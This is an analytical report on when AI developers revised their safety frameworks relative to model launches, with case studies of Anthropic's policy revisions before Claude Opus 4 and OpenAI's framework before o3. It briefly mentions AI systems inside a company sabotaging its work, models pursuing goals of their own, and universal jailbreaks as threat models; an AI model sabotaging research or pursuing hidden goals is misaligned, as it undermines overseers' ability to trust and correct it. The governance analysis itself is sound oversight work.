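# The Timing of AI Safety Framework Revisions Relative to Model Launches and Capability Thresholds

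## What safety frameworks are and why the date of a revision matters

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and which safeguards it must have in place once a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation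 of AI research.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve contain some provision for changing the document.

### The if-then rule

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until they are ready. These commitments appeal partly because they can win support both from people who expect dangerous models next year and from people who never expect them, since the doubters think the commitments will require little beyond testing.

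To apply the rule, a developer first describes how a model could cause severe harm and identifies the ability it would need to do so, which is the capability threshold. Staff then run evaluations, which are tests meant to show how close a model is to the threshold. They can hardly ask untrained volunteers to try to build a weapon with the model's help, so they use substitute tests, most of them easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy substitute is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not have reached it, so some developers leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the threshold is near. A threshold crossing is the developer's decision that a model has reached the threshold, though often the developer says only that it cannot rule this out.

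Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company decides in advance which scores on automated tests count as warning signs. A high score can lead to slower work with outside experts, and OpenAI bases its final finding on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A model at the High level needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, the company must also contain the risk of severe harm during development, whether or not it plans a release. Anthropic has arranged its safeguards in AI Safety Levels instead. The third, ASL-3, combines stronger protection against misuse with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

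A hypothetical company called Larkspur has a rule that if a model can break into at least 10 of 20 mock office networks without human help, no outside user gets it until the company's filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts at such misuse. On 1 March, the newest model breaks into 12 networks, and the filters stop 95 of every 100 attempts. Larkspur must therefore hold the model back and improve the filters.

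But Larkspur also wrote the rule. On 10 March, with a launch planned for the 20th, it puts a new version into effect that sets the threshold at 15 networks. The model now falls short and launches on time. Larkspur may have an excellent reason for the change. Its engineers may have found that the mock networks ran software no real office has used for years, so the old test exaggerated the danger. But the new text could read the same if Larkspur made the change because its sales department had promised customers a date.

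### Who may change the rule

Real developers have the same freedom, with some internal checks. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision on launches and on changes to the framework. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, but company leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the board. Magic, a small developer of coding models, requires board approval and advice from outside safety experts before it raises its threshold, but no outsider holds a veto there or at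 the other two companies.

Developers interpret their rules as well as write them. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D threshold, which covers AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research (Anthropic, 2026). The company added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A developer that wants a different result can therefore either read the existing text generously or revise it. A study of revision dates will miss every generous reading, because only revisions leave a dated record.

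Legislators have begun to regulate how developers document changes to their safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to give each update a version number, a date and a changelog that explains the reasons. The 30-day window in California lets a developer amend its framework and launch a model before explaining the amendment. Anthropic had set itself a stricter rule by promising to update the public text before any change takes effect.

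A revision shortly before a launch is not necessarily improper, and several developers have planned revisions for the point when they look most suspicious. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has promised to define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches the current one. Magic tied its adoption of a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities to its models' score on a coding benchmark. Companies that keep such commitments will revise near a threshold crossing, and an outsider who sees only the revision and launch dates cannot distinguish them from a company like Larkspur, which was under pressure from its sales department.

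### Seven dates, of which outsiders usually see three

"When did the company change its rule?" sounds like a question with one answer. In practice at least seven dates bear on it, and they need not fall in this order:

1. Internal awareness: staff first see results that suggest a dangerous ability.
2. The capability decision: the responsible people conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or may have.
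3. Approval: leadership or the board adopts a revision.
4. The effective date: the new text begins to bind the company.
5. Publication: outsiders can read the new text.
6. First internal use: employees begin to use the model in their own work.
7. Launch: the company releases the model to outside users.

Outsiders normally see the effective date, the publication date and the launch. They tend to learn of the capability decision only at launch, when the developer publishes its test results. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI committed to releasing its findings with each frontier model. Developers mostly do not disclose the dates of internal awareness, approval and first internal use.

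OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in 2026 is unusually well documented. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, as Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later confirmed 7 August as the date of the internal determination. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the firmer finding that Astra did meet the threshold. The release followed two days later, with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Even with this record, anyone measuring the timing must choose which dates to use. The two capability decisions were 25 days apart, and the launch itself was staggered. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described access for a limited set of organisations first,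 with paying subscribers and software developers to follow "in the coming days".

A company can publish a change weeks after making it. Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. The revised policy was a companion document, not the framework itself, but using its publication date would still place the change at least 24 days late.

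The date a model is first used internally deserves more attention than it gets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If a safeguard must be in place during development or before employees use a model, the launch is the wrong date to measure from, because the rule has already applied for weeks or months by then. California's law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule.

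The usual measure of closeness is lead time, the number of days between a revision taking effect and the launch or crossing that follows it. Larkspur's lead time was ten days, from 10 to 20 March, which anyone can compute from public announcements. The nine days between the test on 1 March and the revision on 10 March are more telling, because they show that Larkspur had the score when it moved the threshold. An outsider cannot tell from lead time alone whether a company revised without knowing the result or because of it.

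### Five explanations for a revision close to a launch

More than one of the following can hold for the same document, especially when a rewrite changes many clauses at once.

Preparation means the developer revises its framework because it has learned from an approaching model what the rules must now cover. OpenAI described its safeguards in similar terms in August 2026, saying it had strengthened them in June 2025 as its models neared the High threshold for biology and was "applying the same principle" to Astra. On this account, a short lead time is a sign that the developer is paying attention.

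Accommodation means that the developer revises its framework so that an upcoming model can proceed when the old version would have delayed or blocked it. This requires a loosening, which is a change that reduces the requirements on the developer. The loosening may be a single footnote in a revision that is otherwise stricter.

A common cause is a third factor that determines the date of both the revision and the launch. For instance, a company might conclude from new test results, in the same week, that a model is ready to sell and that one of the framework's thresholds makes no sense. The revision and the launch would then coincide even though neither caused the other.

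An outside deadline can set the date of a revision without affecting the launch, in which case any closeness between the two is a coincidence. The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new Californian and European rules. If a deadline also moves the launch, it counts as a common cause of both dates.

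Some revisions will fall close to a model launch by chance, because developers release models often and some also revise their frameworks often. Anthropic, for example, put four versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026.

### The cases

This report counts days from a revision's effective date if the developer gives one, and otherwise from the date on the document or its publication date. Astra is an exception because OpenAI launched it before rewriting its framework. On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify" its new training safeguards.

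| Company | Revision | Launch or capability decision | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 before |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 (first version) | Llama 4, 5 April 2025 | 61 before |
| Google DeepMind | 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0, general release, 5 February 2025 | 1 before |
| Anthropic | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 before |
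| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 1 before |
| Anthropic | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and first use of ASL-3, 22 May 2025 | 8 before |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 42 after |
| Google DeepMind | 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 57 before |
| Anthropic | 24 February 2026 | Decision that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D threshold, 10 February 2026 | 14 after |
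| Anthropic | 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, limited release, 7 April 2026 | 5 before |
| Anthropic | 26 May 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 14 before |
| OpenAI | No rewrite before launch | Astra: Critical decision, 1 September 2026; launch, 3 September 2026 | None to count |

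## Anthropic's revisions before Claude Opus 4, October 2024 to May 2025

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025, and released a major model within two months after each revision. Version 2.0 was a full rewrite, and version 2.1 added and split capability thresholds. Version 2.2 changed only one footnote, but its timing is more open to question than the rewrite's because it came eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4.

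### Version 2.0 and the missed deadline

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to running fixed tests on its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in training methods. It also required tests every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can add abilities without a new training run. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level that triggered them and the level that concerned it. A model needed ASL-3 if it reached 50% success on a listed set of tasks for autonomous replication, meaning the ability to copy itself and gather resources without human help.

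If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume if it concluded that the test had been too cautious, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. So even in 2023, a model's high score could be a legitimate reason to revise the policy.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), effective 15 October 2024, replaced the fixed tests with a written case that a model is far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the case holds. It doubled the calendar interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. It changed autonomous replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint", so reaching it leads to more testing but no longer automatically requires stronger safeguards. It also added the AI R&D threshold. AI research had appeared in the 2023 version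 only in an early guess about what ASL-4 might cover.

According to the changelog in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic made the revisions because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and because it could not yet predict how large a buffer it needed. It had also come to believe that replication abilities, at the levels it first considered, would not require ASL-3.

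On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and admitted to four shortfalls.

| What Anthropic had done | What it did about it |
|---|---|
| Finished its latest evaluations 3 days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| Replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required | Removed the ambiguity |
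| Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers | Began tracking such gaps |
| Did not design its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer | Dropped the fixed buffer |

In three of the four cases, Anthropic fell short of a rule and later relaxed or reworded it. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track its compliance better. A three-day delay is weak justification by itself for adding three months to the testing interval. Anthropic's better argument is that quarterly deadlines pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. The admission about missing techniques supports this, since hurried staff are likely to skip such steps. But a longer interval also gives a model's abilities more time to grow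 between tests, and the changelog doesn't estimate that added risk.

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, seven days after version 2.0 took effect. Like every model the company had launched until then, it had ASL-2 safeguards, the baseline level. The rewrite accommodated this model only if something in version 1.0 would have hindered its release. The most likely obstacle was the 50% threshold for autonomous replication. However, Anthropic had already replaced the listed tasks in its latest round of tests, so there is no score from that round to compare with the threshold.

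Another candidate is a promise in the old ASL-2 security standard to protect models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic removed that promise in version 2.0, but it had already applied to the models Anthropic was selling, so it was no special obstacle to the new one. The length of the rewrite also suggests months of drafting, so the seven-day gap is weak evidence that Anthropic changed the policy to accommodate the new model.

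### Version 2.1 and the levels above ASL-3

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025, 52 days before Claude Opus 4 launched. The existing threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons became CBRN-3. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Version 2.1 also added a CBRN-4 threshold for help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic defined it as enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

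Anthropic also split the AI R&D threshold in two. AI R&D-4 is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. AI R&D-5 is the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used in training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms multiplied that by a further 2.8, and improvements made after training multiplied it by a further 3, for total growth of about 35-fold a year. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if it produces two years of such growth in one year, which is a factor of 35 squared, or 1,225. Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000.

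In October, Anthropic had required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, its protections against theft of the weights, for either of these abilities, and had expected to need something stronger. With the split in March, it kept ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4 but dropped the expectation of more. It also made another expectation for that level a requirement. Before a model could count as safe, the company would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursues goals of its own. For AI R&D-5, it raised the minimum to ASL-4 security.

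The March text's security requirements would have been easier to meet for a company close to automating its junior researchers. But Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 without finding that it had reached either level, so the launch did not depend on this loosening. Anthropic had also already said in version 2.0 that it would spell out these safeguards once its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

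In March, Anthropic also withdrew a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The change attracted little notice. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It said that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, so the old approach added needless complexity. Anthropic announced the new commitment on its public update page without mentioning the old one, though the policy's changelog covers both.

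### The first use of ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May 2025, with the launch of Claude Opus 4, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, fell below the CBRN-3 threshold but did somewhat better than its predecessors on stand-in tests for biological weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to give its next frontier model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready early and start improving them in use. Before launching Claude Opus 4, it paid outside researchers to attack the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

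Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the company reached its decision on Claude Opus 4. The Frontier Red Team tested versions of the model from different points in training, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests. To be cautious, it compiled the scores of every version, because different versions did best in different fields. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the findings, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

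Claude Opus 4 did substantially better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers reported that it "performed qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested". Anthropic concluded only that it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, and called the use of ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action". Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model launched the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

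Anthropic's announcement leaves unclear whether the precaution was voluntary. The company wrote that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by using a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, and that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold. But in the same announcement, it described a stricter rule, under which ASL-3 is mandatory for any model that it has not yet determined to be far enough below a threshold. Under the policy, if Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it will act as though the model has crossed it.

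On this reading, Anthropic was obliged to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as soon as it could not rule out CBRN-3, whatever the model's actual capabilities. "Precautionary" fairly describes what the company knew about the model, but it should not be taken to mean that the company was free to choose ASL-2. A footnote in the policy makes this slightly less clear, because it describes a period in which Anthropic cannot rule out the risk and therefore "choose[s]" to apply the safeguards. The difference matters because a company cannot be in breach of a standard it adopts voluntarily.

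### The promise to define ASL-4

On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of retreating from one of its earliest promises, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". In the same document, it committed more specifically to define ASL-4 capabilities, and design tests to give warning of them, before first training an ASL-3 model. When Anthropic launched a model under ASL-3, Lovely could find no public definition of ASL-4.

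A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, version 2.0. Under the first version, people could speak of an "ASL-3 model", but since version 2.0 the safety levels have referred only to sets of safeguards.

In the October 2024 text, Anthropic still promised to add the capability thresholds for ASL-4, and to assess any model that needed ASL-3 against them before deploying it. It moved the deadline from training to deployment, and promised thresholds in place of a full set of warning tests. It did not explicitly withdraw the older commitment until March 2025. Counting from October puts the change 219 days before Claude Opus 4, while counting from March puts it 52 days before, when the company had already concluded from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that ASL-3 was close.

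Evan Hubinger, who heads Alignment Stress Testing at Anthropic, rejected a version of the charge that was circulating online. Writing in a personal capacity, he said the ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, were "clearly specified in the current RSP". Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release, found that it was not ASL-4, and described the tests in the system card. Hubinger's team had reviewed the evidence for that decision.

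Lovely replied that the 2023 promise covered evaluations as well as thresholds. Anthropic also contacted Obsolete after publication to point out the thresholds. Lovely added this response to the article and again answered that the current policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations". One of Hubinger's two examples was wrong, because AI R&D-4 requires only ASL-3 security, while AI R&D-5 requires ASL-4 security. Hubinger later agreed that the terminology was confusing, and Lovely clarified that the complaint was about Anthropic changing its promise, not dropping ASL-4 altogether.

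Hubinger was right about thresholds, since CBRN-4 had been in the policy since 31 March and Anthropic had ruled it out for the new model. Lovely was right that Anthropic had promised more in 2023, though the gap was narrower than the headline suggests. The system card lists a test called "ASL-4 expert red teaming", so some evaluations existed by launch day. However, the original commitment required Anthropic to define them before it trained an ASL-3 model any further, which it may have done internally.

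Version 2.2 still did not specify what safeguards the ASL-4 standards would require, and Anthropic planned to "add more information about what those entail in a future update". This broke the 2023 promise to "define ASL-4" if that meant defining the safeguards as well as the dangerous capabilities. The passages about evaluations suggest that the promise covered only the capabilities, but the general passage about defining future levels "and their safety measures" over time suggests that it covered both.

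If the first version had remained in force, Anthropic would have had to finish the ASL-4 warning tests before it trained Claude Opus 4 past the ASL-3 warning signs. That might have delayed the model by weeks or not at all, depending on what the company had already prepared. More broadly, Lovely asked what a commitment is worth if the company can change it. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time and cited the approval process, which involves the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely responded that Anthropic's website listed only four directors, although *TIME* had reported a year earlier that the trust would have chosen three of five by November 2024.

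### Version 2.2 and the insider footnote

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic rewrote the footnote that limits which employees are included.

| | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
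|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic must mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | No definition | Has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request time-limited access |
| When Anthropic will do more | As part of its ASL-4 preparations | As part of its preparations for higher security levels |

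The new definition of "sophisticated" depends on access rather than skill. An engineer who works with the weights every day and copies them onto a drive is a sophisticated insider, while a gifted hacker in the accounts department with no access to those systems is a basic one. The new standard therefore excludes an engineer who took a bribe from a criminal gang, whereas the old text required Anthropic to count that engineer as part of its insider risk and to mitigate "most" of that risk.

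Anthropic called this a "minor revision". The number of employees it affects depends on how the company controls access. In its non-binding security plans of October 2024, Anthropic intended to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and let staff request temporary access with a colleague's approval. If Anthropic followed that plan, most employees who need the weights for their work would be able to request time-limited access, and version 2.2 excludes employees who can do so.

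Insiders would still face obstacles. At the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It had also begun limiting how fast data can leave its secure systems, which makes it harder to remove files as large as a model's weights unnoticed. It committed to keep improving its protection against "more sophisticated insider threats". The change lowered Anthropic's security requirements, but its actual security may have been better than the new minimum.

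In the changelog, Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that triggers the standard. At CBRN-3, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. The few employees who might be able to steal a model add little to the risk. At AI R&D-4, the main danger is that AI systems inside the company sabotage its work, which generally requires no theft.

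Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputed these reasons the day after the launch. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. If the phrase covers every way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, the standard could exclude a large share of the technical staff from the threats it requires Anthropic to protect against. Greenblatt also doubted that a company could be well protected against organised criminals without being protected against such employees, since attackers often hack an employee and use that person's access. He added that employees can judge security fairly easily by asking how they would steal the weights themselves, but they lose this way of checking the company if it does not aim to stop them.

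Greenblatt partly agreed with Anthropic about the weapons threshold. Theft may matter little for CBRN-3 alone, although thieves might take a valuable model for other reasons and let it spread. Anthropic's argument about AI research seemed weaker to Greenblatt. A stolen model that can do a junior researcher's work could speed up a careless or hostile developer, even if nobody uses it to build a weapon. ASL-3 security also has to suffice for every model between AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, and Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic might not need ASL-4 security until AI had made research about five times faster.

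This objection is persuasive for AI R&D-4. Anthropic had made protection against theft one of its two requirements for that threshold, so it is odd to justify weakening the protection on the ground that theft is mostly irrelevant. The disagreement about CBRN-3 was small, though, and that was the relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4 because it was the one Anthropic could not rule out.

### Whether Anthropic met the old text

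Greenblatt also questioned whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy. Once the company could not rule out that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, the policy required it to have them in place. If it could not apply them at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that failed too, Anthropic had to delete the weights. Greenblatt suspected that the company's security satisfied the new footnote but not the old one, since otherwise it had little reason to change the text. If so, Anthropic might have been in breach before 14 May.

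That conclusion depends on when Anthropic made its capability decision.

| Status of Claude Opus 4 | Insider rule in force | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic decided before 14 May that it could not rule out CBRN-3 | Old footnote | It had to meet the old rule, or use equally strong interim measures, until the revision |
| Anthropic decided between 14 and 22 May | New footnote | No breach of the old rule, but the decision came at most eight days before launch |
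| Anthropic applied ASL-3 voluntarily, with no duty to do so | Neither, for this model | No breach, whatever the date |

Greenblatt listed innocent explanations for a decision before 14 May. Anthropic might have met the old standard for a while with measures too burdensome to keep up, or a late security review might have found a weakness that the company covered with temporary measures until it changed the rule. Greenblatt thought the decision could also have come after 14 May, but hoped it had not. Postponing a decision until an easier rule applied would have been worse than failing to meet the old rule and admitting it.

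Anthropic could plausibly have made the formal decision after 14 May. According to the company, the final determination rested partly on the "production release candidates", the nearly finished versions of the model, which come late in development. But the same process had produced results throughout training, and Anthropic had planned since Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use ASL-3 for its next leading model. It could therefore have known for weeks before the formal decision that it would need the standard. The date of the decision would show whether Anthropic broke its rule, but not whether it changed the rule with this model in mind.

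The old wording makes it hard to judge whether Anthropic could have met it. A firm that stops every employee without access to the weights might claim to have mitigated "most insider risk", because most employees have no access, but most of the danger might come from the minority who do. The Responsible Scaling Officer had authority to interpret the policy where it was ambiguous, so Anthropic could have adopted the more lenient reading and left the text alone. Instead it revised the footnote, which gave critics a visible change to examine, and Greenblatt thanked the company for publishing a marked-up comparison of the versions.

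Full protection against insiders with access would also have been burdensome. In the strictest arrangement Greenblatt described, researchers work without an internet connection, and a randomly chosen colleague inspects their code and commands whenever they do anything unusual with the weights. This gave Anthropic a practical motive to narrow the footnote before the standard first applied to its main model.

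A more favourable explanation fits the dates about as well. Before it could launch a model under ASL-3, Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that it satisfied each part of the standard. Staff drafting that report in the spring of 2025 would have had to decide what "most insider risk" meant, probably for the first time for an actual model, and might have found the phrase too vague to certify. That would explain why the revision came just before the launch and added definitions, but not why it excluded everyone who can request access. The footnote stayed in place until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so it was not a temporary exemption for one launch.

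It remains a serious possibility that Anthropic revised the standard to accommodate Claude Opus 4. Anthropic loosened the standard shortly before the model needed it, and after deciding to apply it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed the revision and also decided what the model required. Greenblatt objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust, but did not think slightly weaker security for this model was a grave danger, and considered most other companies' precautions worse.

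### What remains unknown

The system card describes the capability decision without giving its date. Anthropic explained why it thought the new footnote in May was justified, but not what prompted the change. Outsiders do not know how many employees can request access to the weights, or whether the company used any interim measures before 14 May.

Anthropic had been more forthcoming in October 2024, when it published a list of its own shortfalls alongside the new rules, including a delay of only three days. Its update log for version 2.2 has no such list. The company may have had nothing to report, since it had promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible breaches, or nobody inside the company may have raised the question.

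Much of the answer should be in two reports the policy required Anthropic to produce. The Capability Report would show what the company knew about the model and when, and the Safeguards Report would show which insiders its controls could stop. The board and the trust received both reports, while the public received summaries. Anthropic had also committed to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. A reviewer with access to both reports could check whether the capability decision came before 14 May and, if it did, whether the controls in place that day satisfied the old footnote.

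## OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework one day before o3, April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and launched o3 and o4-mini the next day. OpenAI had announced the rewrite in February, and o3 probably did not need the changes to launch, so the one-day gap is less concerning than it looks beside the eight days between Anthropic's footnote and Claude Opus 4. The new rules mattered more in July, when OpenAI first released a system that it treated as High capability.

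### Ten weeks' notice

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published on 7 February 2025 ahead of the Paris summit, said the company was revising its framework, including the risk thresholds and safeguards, and planned to publish the new version "later this year". OpenAI released it 67 days later. The changes were the framework's first since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*.

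OpenAI continued to apply the 2023 framework, including to GPT-4.5 in February. On Monday 14 April, it launched GPT-4.1, a family of models that were especially good at programming, without the system card (a report on safety tests) that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025). OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on 15 April and released o3 on 16 April.

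OpenAI (2025) published a system card for o3 and o4-mini on launch day and described them as the first models released under version 2. Most of the testing must have happened before version 2 was published, because OpenAI ran tests throughout training and METR alone spent 15 days on early versions of the two models. Staff may have worked from a draft of the new thresholds, or collected the results first and compared them with the thresholds at the end. In both cases, outsiders could not read version 2 until the assessment was almost over.

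OpenAI also wrote the new framework with o3 in mind. It named o3 as an example of a model the framework covers and used the step from o1 to o3 to illustrate one generation of progress. A company writing rules for its next models can be expected to have those models in mind, and this does not show that OpenAI adjusted the rules to suit them.

### The end of Medium, and of persuasion

Under the 2023 text, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It rated each category both before and after applying safeguards. In version 2, it kept only High and Critical, explaining that the lower levels "were not operationally involved" in its work.

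This is roughly right for release decisions, because a model that moved from Low to Medium faced no new restrictions. But the ratings also gave outsiders a rough measure of progress. They could see a model reach Medium and know that the next level would limit its release. Under version 2, a model far below High gets the same formal result as one just below it, so outsiders depend on OpenAI to describe the difference.

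The removal of persuasion drew more criticism. In 2023, OpenAI had defined a Medium model as one about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. A High model would match a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Axios noted that recent models had already reached Medium. OpenAI moved some other dangers, including nuclear weapons and autonomous replication, to a new list of "research categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. It left persuasion off that list too.

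OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria. It would instead restrict the use of its products in political campaigns and investigate influence operations. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework's purpose was "to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it was only part of the company's safety work.

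*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought it a mistake to downgrade the danger of persuasion while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, or to people in authoritarian states, than to the average user. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to rely on the terms of service, since persuasion is hard to test before release and its harms are less clear-cut than those of a biological weapon.

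OpenAI's reasoning is convincing for persuasion at the Medium level, where other people can rebut propaganda and investigators can close accounts. It is weaker for the old Critical level, because people persuaded by a model may not think anything needs fixing, so the harm could last even if it is reversible in principle. OpenAI could have kept a threshold for that extreme case and dropped the rest.

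Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems approached them. Persuasion partly fits that description, since OpenAI's models had risen to Medium but were not close to High in any published rating. Biology is a counterexample, because OpenAI kept the category even though its models were much nearer the threshold.

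### Releasing High models

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing models rated High, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above Medium. This makes the change sound larger than it was, because the old limit applied to the rating after mitigations. OpenAI could already release a model that was High without safeguards if the safeguards brought it down to Medium, and it suggested restricting access to trusted parties as one way to do this. The 2023 document includes an example in which staff rate a model High for persuasion, add mitigations that lower the rating to Medium, and approve the release.

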